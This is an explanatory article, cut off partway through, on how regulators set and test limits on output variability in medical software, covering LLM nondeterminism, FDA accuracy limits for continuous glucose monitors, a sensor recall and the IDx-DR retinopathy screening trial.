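# How regulators limit variation in the output of medical and safety-critical software

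## What output variability is and how a limit on it is written

Output variability is the difference in a program's output across repeated runs, operating conditions or versions. Most conventional programs vary very little. A payroll program, for example, returns the same pay whenever it is given the same hours and rates. Software that measures a patient, interprets a camera image or runs on a machine-learning model often varies more, and some of it is now used where an error can injure someone. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear reactors and automated vehicles therefore have to decide how much variation to accept and how manufacturers must show that a product stays within that limit. Much of their vocabulary comes from measurement science, where the same problem arose with scales, thermometers and laboratory tests.

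*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) reports an example of one input producing different outputs. Suzuki gave large language models (programs that generate text) public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents on blood glucose meters and asked whether each meter's documents met a given requirement. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Suzuki sent the request for this requirement to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 five times in one day, without changing a byte. One run returned "Satisfied", another "Not satisfied", and the other three "Cannot determine". The two opposite answers quoted different studies from the same document. Suzuki sent 70 such requests to fourteen commercial deployments (each a single model reached through one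 provider's service). Over two days, twelve of the fourteen changed their answer to at least one request.

### Where the variation comes from

Random sampling is the best-known cause of output variability. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software around it draws one, so two runs can diverge at any word. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable words, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Eight of Suzuki's deployments did not support that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but its answers to 4 of the 70 requests still changed within a day.

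Some of the variation that sampling does not explain depends on when a request is sent, because providers process many customers' requests together in batches. As Joshi, Aggarwal, Saha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a prompt can get a different completion only because it shared its batch with different requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly alters the total, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks. Suzuki isolated this effect on a private server with eight senders working at once. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) returned 350 outputs identical to those it gave when requests came one at a time. Without that software, the text changed on 58 of 70 requests and the answer on 5.

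Equipment and operators differ between sites. A nurse may place a sensor a little lower on the arm, or a hospital may run the same program on another processor. Suzuki's own system reproduced all 776 of its assessments on one type of graphics processor, but 34 answers changed on another type.

Output can also vary when the input, or the measurement that produces it, varies. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini gave the same diagnosis every time a case was repeated, but that irrelevant additions to the prompt changed the diagnosis in 30% of ChatGPT's cases and 40% of Gemini's. The same problem arises when a phone camera photographs a skin lesion in different light.

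Finally, someone may have changed the program. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider can put a new version behind an unchanged model name, so that a customer sees a different output for no visible reason. To tell these causes apart, testers have to vary one while holding the others constant, and they need more than one session. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered each request the same way in all five runs on a given day, but its answers to one or two requests differed between days.

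### Nondeterministic and adaptive software

Nondeterministic software can give different outputs for identical input. Adaptive software changes its own behaviour after release by learning from new data. Either property can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A language model with fixed parameters and random sampling doesn't learn from its users but still varies from run to run. A hospital alarm that reset its threshold every night using that day's patient data would treat the same reading identically between resets, but might treat it differently a month later.

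The glossary of FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) defines a "locked" model as one that returns the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The term is clearer if it covers only the second property, since software that does not change between releases may still sample its outputs at random.

In PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a set of draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, European and international inspectors of medicine factories treat the properties separately. They would bar models that keep learning in use from critical tasks, and would also bar models that might not give identical outputs for identical inputs. They conclude from these conditions that large language models should not be used for critical tasks. Suzuki's server weakens that inference, because a language model served in the right way did return identical outputs.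 The draft was still not final in October 2026, and Suzuki reports that its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models according to risk.

The two properties call for different tests. A manufacturer can measure nondeterminism before release by running the same cases many times, but it cannot measure behaviour that the software has yet to learn. Updates that a manufacturer writes and ships are a third case, and FDA can authorise some of them in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

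### Agreement, bias and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely outputs agree when someone tests the same case again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when operators, sites, equipment or other conditions change. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses the terms this way. The international vocabulary of measurement, which *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) reprints, specifies that repeatability requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Calling a device repeatable therefore means little unless the manufacturer lists the conditions it held constant.

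Bias, in measurement, is a consistent error in one direction. Suppose a sample has a true value of 100. Device A reads it as 110 three times in a row, and device B reads 92, 100 and 108. A is perfectly repeatable with a bias of 10. B has no bias on average, but its readings have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their mean) of 8. Dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 8%. A technician can correct A by subtracting 10, but subtracting a fixed amount would not reduce the variation in B's readings. FDA's 2024 glossary gives "bias" another meaning, the unequal treatment of groups of people.

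To assess bias, testers need a reference standard, which is the measurement or expert judgement they treat as correct. For yes-or-no outputs, they compare the software with this standard using two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a program flags 88 of them and 45 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 88% and its specificity is 95%.

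A repeatability study needs no reference standard, so FDA suggests it as a cheap way to improve a model before an expensive clinical trial. Without a reference standard, however, the study cannot detect a program that gives the same wrong answer every time. Some devices cannot have such a study. Nobody should irradiate a patient repeatedly just to check whether the scans agree, and when a monitor tracks changing blood flow, the true value changes between measurements.

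### The parts of a limit

A limit on output variability must be specific enough for a product to fail it, so requiring that outputs "be consistent" is not enough. A testable limit has six parts, shown below for an invented program that measures kidney stones on CT scans.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What testers measure | Width of the stone in millimetres |
| Comparator | What they measure it against | Average of three radiologists' measurements |
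| Permitted error | How far off one output may be | 1 mm in either direction |
| Share of cases | How many outputs must be that close | More than 90% |
| Confidence | How strong the evidence must be | One-sided 95% lower bound above 90% |
| Conditions of use | Which patients, users and equipment | Adults, stones of 3 to 20 mm, five listed scanners |

When the manufacturer fixes all this before testing, it has an acceptance criterion. Both FDA and *Annex 22* call for setting the criterion first, because a team that has seen the results can nearly always find a rule that its product passes.

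Whether software meets a limit on variability can depend on which quantity is measured. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models that ordered tests and drugs in a simulated medical records system, running each task five times with identical inputs. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, 43 of the 50 tasks led to an order in at least one run. The set of orders varied across the five runs in all 43 of those tasks (100%). Only 28 (65%) varied in a coded value, a dose or the substance measured, and only 21 (49%) varied in the benchmark's pass-or-fail score. The number of tasks that vary at least once also rises as testers add runs, so the paper reports a second figure that does not rise with more runs, the average share of pairs of runs that disagreed, which was 78%.

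The share of cases can also be manipulated less obviously, by excluding hard cases. FDA describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as too poor to use. That app will probably look more accurate, because many of the photographs it rejects are hard cases. To correct for this, FDA would have the manufacturer report how many cases the app rejected and recalculate the result as if the model had got them all wrong. Averages across patients can similarly hide poor results for one group, so *Annex 22* allows separate criteria for subgroups.

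How much error to permit depends on the harm it could cause. Under ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, manufacturers consider how probable and how severe a harm would be. A one-millimetre error in measuring a kidney stone matters little if the stone will pass unaided, but a good deal if it is near the size at which a surgeon would operate. Participants in a workshop held by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this reasoning to language models. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, some of them would forbid unsupervised use where an error could be severe, require close human supervision for clinical notes, and be less strict about administrative work. They also saw that limiting one kind of error can increase another. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers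 clinicians' questions from British guidelines, produced no seriously misleading inventions in 333 tests, against 6 in 80 for a general GPT model. But in 35 tests it wrongly reported that it lacked the information to answer, an error that the general model never made and that a limit on inventions alone would have missed.

### Confidence bounds

Suppose the performance goal, a fixed minimum that a product must be shown to exceed, is 85% correct, and a product gets 88% right in testing. Whether it passes depends on the number of tests. A small sample can flatter a mediocre product, so the regulator looks at a confidence bound: the worst true rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. For a success rate *p* in *n* independent tests, a common approximation to the one-sided 95% lower bound is

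*p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 tests, the lower bound is about 82.7%, so the true rate could plausibly be below 85% and the product fails. With 1,000 tests and the same observed rate of 88%, the bound is about 86.3% and the product passes. The rule protects patients because a product whose true rate is only 85% would pass about one time in twenty. FDA is typically stricter and uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. The multiplier becomes 1.96 and the bounds fall to about 81.6% and 86.0%, but the verdicts stay the same. FDA does not generally accept the observed 88% alone as the main evidence.

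A manufacturer has its own reason to run more tests, which is to avoid having a good product rejected. Under the one-sided rule, an observed rate of 88% just passes at about 320 tests. A product whose true rate is 88% would score below that, and so fail, in about half of trials of this size.

The bound depends heavily on the results being independent. Suppose the 1,000 results are ten runs on each of 100 patients. If the software gives each patient the same answer ten times, the last 900 results add no information, and the correct bound is still 82.7%. FDA warns that analysts who ignore such repetition will get intervals that are too narrow. A perfect score also leaves uncertainty. Suzuki found no changed answers in 70 requests, but the data were still consistent with a true share of changed answers of up to 4.2%. Ruling out very rare failures takes far more tests.

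### Non-inferiority margins

It often makes sense to compare a product with the method it would replace. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance, relative to that method, that the regulator will accept. Suppose the existing method detects 90% of cases, the new software detects 88%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. If each figure comes from a separate group of 1,000 patients, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is about 4.3 points, which is within the margin, so the software passes. With 200 patients in each group, the bound is about 7.1 points, and the software fails. A regulator might accept a small loss because the software is quicker or reaches patients who now get no test.

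The important feature of a non-inferiority rule is that the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. A trial too small to detect a difference fails, whereas in an ordinary comparison its result of "no significant difference" could be mistaken for evidence that the products perform equally well. FDA also wants the device and its comparator tested on the same patients, so that neither gets the easier cases. Even with well-run trials, performance can fall by nearly 15 points over three generations if each new product only has to come within 5 points of the last. *Annex 22* allows no such margin. It calls for criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the factory has to know how well that process performed.

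### Safety cases

No single limit covers all the ways an aircraft or a reactor can fail, so engineers assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with one claim, such as that the kidney-stone program is safe enough to help a urologist plan treatment, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Separate claims might rest on an accuracy trial, a reproducibility study across hospitals, and observations that urologists caught a wrong measurement when shown one. If part of the software is too complex to verify, the argument may rely on runtime assurance, in which a simpler component overrides that part at a set limit.

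Reviewers of a safety case examine its assumptions most closely. If a hospital buys a scanner that is not among the five listed, the accuracy trial no longer supports the claim at that hospital, however many patients the trial included.

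## The error limit for glucose monitors

People with diabetes use continuous glucose monitors to track their blood glucose without pricking a finger for every measurement. Many take insulin, a hormone that lowers glucose, and choose the dose based on the monitor's reading. Some let a program set the dose from the reading. FDA regulations specify what share of a monitor's readings may be wrong and by how much.

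### From electric current to insulin dose

A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid just beneath the skin rather than in blood. The Dexcom G6, which FDA authorised in March 2018, does this with a thin probe. According to FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Dexcom G6 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, an enzyme called glucose oxidase reacts with glucose to produce hydrogen peroxide, which generates a current proportional to the glucose concentration. An algorithm in the attached transmitter converts the current to milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL), and the transmitter sends a new value every five minutes.

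The conversion can go wrong because the same current does not always indicate the same amount of glucose. Schrangl, Reiterer and colleagues (2018), in *Limits to the Evaluation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, explain that a sensor's sensitivity depends on where and how the user inserted it and on when it was made. Sensitivity also drifts, mostly in the first 24 hours, as the immune system walls off the probe.

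Glucose also takes time to pass from the blood into the fluid around the probe. Schrangl and colleagues use a simple model,

τ × (rate of change of fluid glucose) = blood glucose − fluid glucose,

with a delay τ of about 11 minutes. If blood glucose falls steadily at 2 mg/dL per minute, fluid glucose settles at 2 × 11 = 22 mg/dL above it. A sensor that measured the fluid perfectly would then show 82 when the blood was at 60. Many monitors' algorithms predict ahead to make up for part of this delay.

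*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) identifies overdosing and underdosing as the main hazards of automated insulin delivery. If the sensor reads too high, the program gives insulin that the patient does not need, and glucose can fall until the patient has a seizure or loses consciousness. If it reads too low, the program withholds insulin and glucose climbs. A person may notice that a reading does not match how they feel, but the program doses from the reading alone, even while the patient sleeps.

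Designers add safeguards to the dosing program, but some of them rely on the same sensor. The trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* capped the rate of insulin and stopped delivery when the sensor read 77 mg/dL or less, or when glucose was dropping rapidly. If the sensor showed a steady 110 mg/dL while blood glucose was actually 60, only the cap would protect the patient.

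### The eleven limits

When FDA authorised the G6, it created a class of "integrated" monitors, which can send their readings to other devices such as insulin-dosing programs. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the requirements for these monitors to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355. The manufacturer must take blood from people wearing the monitor, measure its glucose with a precise laboratory method, and compare each result with the monitor's reading at that time. The comparisons for adults must meet eleven limits.

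| Monitor shows | Permitted error | Minimum share of readings | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | Over 85% | One-sided 95% lower |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | Over 98% | One-sided 95% lower |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | Over 70% | One-sided 95% lower |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | Over 99% | One-sided 95% lower |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | Over 80% | One-sided 95% lower |
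| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | Over 99% | One-sided 95% lower |
| Any value in its range | 20% | Over 87% | One-sided 95% lower |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Blood never above 180 mg/dL | All | None |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Blood never below 70 mg/dL | All | None |
| Rise faster than 1 mg/dL per minute | Blood not falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute | At most 1% exceptions | None |
| Fall faster than 1 mg/dL per minute | Blood not rising faster than 2 mg/dL per minute | At most 1% exceptions | None |

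Where the table lists a confidence bound, the bound itself has to exceed the minimum share.

The FDA groups readings by the value the monitor showed, not by the true blood value. This makes sense because the patient or program has to act on the reading. In children wearing the G6, 76.1% of readings below 70 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL of the blood value. When the blood value was below 70 mg/dL, 87.4% of readings were that close. The G6 was fairly accurate when a child's glucose was low, but it also showed low values when glucose was not low.

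Below 70 mg/dL the permitted error is a fixed amount, and from 70 upwards it is a percentage of the blood value. FDA's order does not give the reason, but neither kind of limit would work across the whole range. A 15% limit would allow an error of only 7.5 mg/dL at 50 mg/dL, and a fixed limit of 15 mg/dL would allow only 5% at 300. The G6's average error in adults was larger in mg/dL at high glucose values but smaller as a percentage. It was 13.8% for readings below 54 (roughly 7 mg/dL at 50) and 7.1% for readings above 250 (roughly 21 mg/dL at 300).

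The same percentage error can also be safe at one glucose level and dangerous at another. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* (Torimoto and Okada, 2026) uses the Clarke error grid, a chart that sorts errors by the treatment mistakes they could cause. A reading of 400 when blood glucose is 310 falls in the grid's safe zone, even though it is 29% too high. A reading of 80 when blood glucose is 65 is a smaller error, at 23%, but it falls in a dangerous zone because the patient could miss a low glucose level. FDA's limits are loose in this second case because the monitor shows 80, which puts the reading in the middle range, where almost 30% of readings may be off by more than 15%.

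The 40 mg/dL and 40% limits restrict extreme errors. Nearly 15% of low readings may be off by more than 15 mg/dL, and without a further limit most of those could be off by 100 mg/dL. An average would not reveal this either, because two sensors with the same average error can differ greatly in how often they produce large errors. Blauw and colleagues considered an average error of around 12% acceptable for automated dosing but large errors a problem.

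FDA also prohibits readings that would lead to the opposite of the correct treatment. A monitor may not read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. These two limits have no confidence bound, so a manufacturer meets them if no such reading occurs in its study.

The limits on trends matter because a false rise can prompt a dose of insulin while glucose is dropping. They cover only reversals of direction, so a monitor that shows nearly steady glucose during a fast fall breaks neither limit. This happened in roughly one in twelve of the comparisons in which an adult's glucose was falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute, a figure calculated from the G6's trend data.

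None of the eleven limits covers repeatability, which can't be tested with a single sensor because glucose keeps changing. To measure it, Dexcom had 67 people wear two G6 systems at once, and the paired readings differed by 9.6% on average. The FDA published that figure but set no maximum for it, so a sensor that varied too much could be rejected only if its readings were too far from blood glucose measurements.

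The limits for continuous monitors are looser than those for fingerstick meters. According to *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes*, the FDA requires 95% of readings from over-the-counter meters to be within 15% of the comparator. Continuous monitors partly compensate by measuring every few minutes, so a single odd value stands out. Frequent measurement helps much less when an error persists across readings.

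### How the Dexcom G6 passed

Dexcom ran two studies at eleven US centres, which 324 people completed, including 159 adults. The adults spent two or three 12-hour sessions in a clinic, where staff typically took a blood measurement every 15 minutes. In the larger study, staff raised and lowered the glucose of participants aged 13 and over to cover the monitor's range of 40 to 400 mg/dL. The smaller study checked that the new applicator Dexcom planned to sell gave comparable results.

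The next table compares the lower bounds for adults with those of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2, a later monitor, from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

| Limit | Required | Dexcom G6 | FreeStyle Libre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70, within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Below 70, within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| 70 to 180, within 15% | 70% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
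| 70 to 180, within 40% | 99% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Above 180, within 15% | 80% | 82.8% | 90.3% |
| Above 180, within 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Whole range, within 20% | 87% | 88.2% | 88.7% |

The G6 met every limit with less than three percentage points to spare, and four of the seven with less than one. FDA set the limits when it classified the G6, so it already had these results. The limits therefore seem to be based more on what a good sensor could do in 2018 than on how much error patients can tolerate. Manufacturers who applied later, however, knew the limits in advance.

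The 85.4% in the top row comes from 1,920 low readings, of which 88.5% were within 15 mg/dL. If all 1,920 had been independent, the simple normal approximation would put the lower bound at about 87.3%. The actual bound is lower, and working backwards from it gives the number of independent readings that would produce the same uncertainty:

0.885 − 0.854 = 1.645 × √(0.885 × 0.115 / *n*), so *n* ≈ 290.

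The 1,920 readings were equivalent to only about 290 independent ones because readings from the same sensor share its faults. If a sensor has lost sensitivity and reads 20% low at noon, it will probably still read low at 12:15, so the second comparison adds little information. When readings come in equal groups of *m*, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent readings by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 1,920 readings were spread evenly over 159 adults, each adult would have about twelve, and a correlation of 0.5 would make the total equivalent to about 295 independent readings.

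A second sensor on the same person does not fully solve the problem. *Comparator Data Characteristics and Testing Procedures for the Clinical Performance Evaluation* (Eichenlaub, Pleus and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which differences between participants accounted for 44% of the variation in sensors' average errors. The paper recommends including only one sensor per person and application site in the main analysis.

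Analysts can allow for correlated readings by bootstrapping, in which a computer redraws the participants at random thousands of times, keeping each person's readings together, and recalculates the share of accurate readings each time. Polsky, Valent and colleagues (2024) used 5,000 rounds of bootstrapping in *Performance of the Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System in Pregnant Women*, and their bound implies that 1,739 readings carried about as much information as 330 independent ones. The Libre 2's low readings were accurate slightly less often than the G6's (88.1%), but their lower bound was higher because there were 2,550 of them, equivalent to about 590 independent readings.

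A sample of 290 is small for ruling out events that must never happen, because finding none is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

The 1,920 readings also leave out 104 occasions when the monitor displayed "LOW" instead of a number, as it does when its reading is below 40 mg/dL. On 31 of those occasions, the adult's blood glucose was above 60. Counting those 31 as misses and the other 73 as accurate would lower the observed share to 87.6% and the lower bound to about 84.4%, which would fail. FDA had some reason to leave them out, since a program cannot calculate a dose from "LOW" and the G6's instructions warn users not to base treatment on a display without a number.

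A monitor's readings in children do not have to meet the eleven limits. FDA asks for accuracy "similar" to that in adults, or a justification for having no data from children, and decides whether the evidence is acceptable. The lower bound for the G6's low readings in children was 67.5%, well below 85%, though it came from only 352 readings. FDA still authorised the G6 for patients aged two and older.

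Later monitors and modified versions can use a shorter route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Abbott used this route to add a 10-day version of its 14-day Libre 2 sensor. It had not changed the sensor's design or the algorithm, so it reanalysed data from the early days of its existing studies instead of running a new study.

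A monitor that meets the accuracy limits may still be barred from some uses. The Libre 2's lower bounds were all at least as high as the G6's, but its authorisation forbids automated insulin dosing. Taking more than 500 mg of vitamin C a day can also falsely raise its readings. FDA addresses this problem in a separate requirement on interfering substances.

### How study design changes the result

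A manufacturer can get a better result from the same sensor by testing it under easier conditions. Schrangl and colleagues point to studies that reported significantly different average errors for the same monitor. One cause is the comparator, the method used to check the monitor's readings. In their own data, the fingerstick meter read lower than the laboratory analyser, and so did a monitor that staff had calibrated with the meter. The monitor's measured error would therefore depend on which of the two a study used as the comparator. FDA removes much of this freedom by requiring a laboratory method. Eichenlaub and colleagues note that fingertip and vein blood can still give different results, and the regulation does not specify which to use.

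FDA's separate ranges prevent a manufacturer from offsetting poor low readings with easier ones from the middle, but the mix of glucose values within a range can also affect the result. For the G6 in adults, 89.6% of readings from 54 to 69 were within 15 mg/dL, against 84.3% of readings below 54. Only a fifth of the low readings were below 54. If half had been, the share within 15 mg/dL would have been about 87% and its lower bound about 84%, so the same sensor would have failed. Eichenlaub and colleagues call FDA's wording vague on this point, because FDA asks for data "throughout the measuring range" without saying how much must come from the extremes.

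In *Performance of the Intermittently Scanned Continuous Glucose Monitoring (isCGM) System*, the sensor's error also varied with how fast glucose was changing in nineteen people with type 1 diabetes who took a large dose of glucose by mouth. How long the sensor has been worn can matter even more. Polsky and colleagues found 78.6% of G7 readings within 20 mg/dL or 20% on the first day, and 97.3% on the tenth. Most of the first-day sessions began within four hours of insertion. FDA requires consistent performance throughout the wear period but sets no separate pass mark for the first day.

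Eichenlaub and colleagues, many of them members of an international working group on glucose monitoring, propose minimum amounts of difficult data. At least 7.5% of comparisons would have to fall in each of four conditions:

- blood glucose below 70 mg/dL;
- blood glucose above 300 mg/dL;
- a fall fast enough to take glucose below 70 within 30 minutes;
- a rise fast enough to take it above 250 within 30 minutes.

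To produce these conditions, clinic staff would serve a meal and delay the insulin until glucose reached 250 to 300. In a study of 50 people that used a similar procedure, the researchers reached the four minimums by discarding only 3.1% of comparisons, all from the least critical conditions.

The G6 study would have met the two minimums for glucose level, since about 12% of the adults' blood glucose values were below 70 and 11% were above 300. The criticism therefore applies less to the G6's result than to the regulation, which would let another manufacturer run a less demanding test.

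Torimoto and Okada reported in April 2026 that the International Organization for Standardization and the international federation of clinical chemistry were still developing common test protocols for glucose monitors. Europe has historically had no accuracy standard specific to approving these monitors, and experts there have proposed a minimum that draws heavily on FDA's. The *Consensus statement on standardizing CGM evaluation metrics in Latin America* recommends that researchers report which manufacturing lots their sensors came from, and Torimoto and Okada want studies to include at least three lots.

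### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On 24 November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could read lower than the true glucose level. Patients who trust such readings for an extended period may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* puts the recall in the most serious class and says Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. FDA's earlier alert listed 736 serious injuries and the same number of deaths as of 14 November. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that none of the deaths were in the United States. Abbott traced the fault to one production line, according to NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty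 Glucose Sensors*.

A premarket limit cannot catch a fault that enters production after the study, and the study can easily miss a fault that already exists. If 1% of sensors were faulty, a study of 159 people wearing one each would have about a 20% chance of including no faulty sensors. The injuries were even rarer, with roughly one report for every 3,500 affected sensors.

Faulty sensors can also go unnoticed when a study does include them, because FDA's limits apply to the share of accurate readings, not the share of accurate sensors. Suppose one sensor in twenty is always wrong and the rest are within the limit 93% of the time. About 88% of all readings are then within the limit, almost the same as the G6's share for low readings. Errors scattered across all sensors could produce the same share, but they are soon followed by better readings, whereas a bad sensor can mislead its wearer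 for days. Requiring a minimum share of sensors to stay accurate would distinguish the two cases, but the regulation does not do this.

FDA relies on manufacturing controls to limit variation between sensors. The regulation requires checks during production and at release that sensors meet the same performance specifications, but it does not set how many sensors a factory must test or what result should stop a shipment. Once a faulty sensor has reached a patient, the remaining check is a fingerstick test, which FDA recommends in its recall notice when readings don't match symptoms or expectations.

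## Minimum accuracy for automated eye-disease screening

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and can eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. FDA limits both the size and the number of a glucose monitor's errors, but IDx-DR gives a yes-or-no answer, so a regulator can limit only how often it is wrong.

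IDx-DR is for primary care clinics, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Clinic staff photograph both eyes and send the images to the program. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if it does not, the patient should return in 12 months. It can also report that the photographs are too poor to use. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians and reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system.

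### The trial in ten clinics

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the program beforehand and denied IDx access to it and the results until the trial ended.

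Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. If the program rejected the pictures, the staff could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with drops and try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

For the reference standard, a certified photographer then used a different camera to take stereo pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin, who did not see the program's answers, graded the pictures on an established severity scale, and the majority decided the grade. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye reached level 35 on that scale or had macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

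The program detected 87% of cases in the clinics. An almost identical version had detected 97% in a laboratory dataset, where the experts graded the same pictures the program analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the wider reference photographs and partly to the less experienced photographers.

### What the performance goals required

The trial required IDx-DR to meet separate goals for sensitivity and specificity because a single accuracy figure would have been a poor goal. Of the 819 patients in the main analysis, 621 did not have the disease, so a program that cleared everyone would have been right 76% of the time. Sensitivity alone would also have been a poor goal, because a program that flagged everyone would have missed no cases.

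Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on how common the disease is, unlike the share of positive results that are correct. In the trial, 24% of patients had the disease and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients had the disease, about 30% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, lists performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The statistical test used lower figures, so the trial would succeed if it ruled out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%, each with a one-sided 97.5% confidence bound.

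| | Value to rule out | Threshold in FDA's summary | Observed | Estimate from the trial's statistical model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The whole interval for specificity is above both figures. For sensitivity, the lower bound of 81.8% is well above 75% but below 85%. The paper's abstract presents the sensitivity of 87.2% as exceeding an endpoint of 85%, which is true only of the estimate. A trial with the same observed rate would have needed about 750 patients with the disease, nearly four times as many as this one had, to show with the same confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%.

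The 85% figure in the plan was the sensitivity the designers hoped the program had. They calculated that with 149 patients who had the disease, a program with a true sensitivity of 85% would have about an 85% chance of passing the test against the 75% threshold. Partway through the study, they began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough patients with the disease, and they adjusted the specificity estimate to account for this.

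Abràmoff and colleagues say the 85% and 82.5% figures, which they had discussed with FDA, reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They do not derive the figures from the number of missed cases that patients could tolerate. They cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same severity scale. A floor of 75% is just above the highest of those results, though the paper does not connect the two.

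FDA's regulation for retinal software, 21 CFR 886.1100, sets no minimum accuracy. It requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity and to give confidence intervals, but each manufacturer agrees on its own goals with FDA. FDA can clear a program that misses one of these goals, as it did in 2022 with AEYE-DS, whose specificity with two photographs per eye was slightly below the goal. According to Innolitics, the justification was that sensitivity was high and the program would not miss patients with the disease, although it had missed 3 of 57.

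### Patients without a result

The main analysis left out 73 of the 892 patients who completed the trial. The Wisconsin readers had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the program could not use the photographs of the other 33. The program therefore gave a result for 96.1% of the patients with a complete grading (95% interval 94.6% to 97.3%).

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the effect of the 40 missing gradings by assuming that the program had been wrong about all 40 patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%. The program would still have passed the test against 75%, but the whole interval was below 85%.

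They did not do the same for the 33 patients with unusable photographs, as FDA's later draft guidance would recommend. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Counting all 33 as errors gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, with a lower bound of about 78%, and a specificity of 86.3%. These results again pass the statistical test, but the observed sensitivity is below 85%.

Whether an unusable photograph counts as an error depends on what the clinic does next. The program's instructions are to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. If all 33 went to a specialist, the ten with the disease would be found there and the effective sensitivity would be 88.0%, but the other 23 referrals would be unnecessary. If the clinic sent them home instead, the worst-case figure would be closer to the actual sensitivity.

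### Photographing the same people ten times

The main trial could not show whether a patient would get the same answer twice, so IDx ran a separate precision study. Innolitics reproduces FDA's account of it. Twenty-four people from the trial, half of them with the disease, each went through the entire photography procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras of the same model. Sessions were at least 15 minutes apart.

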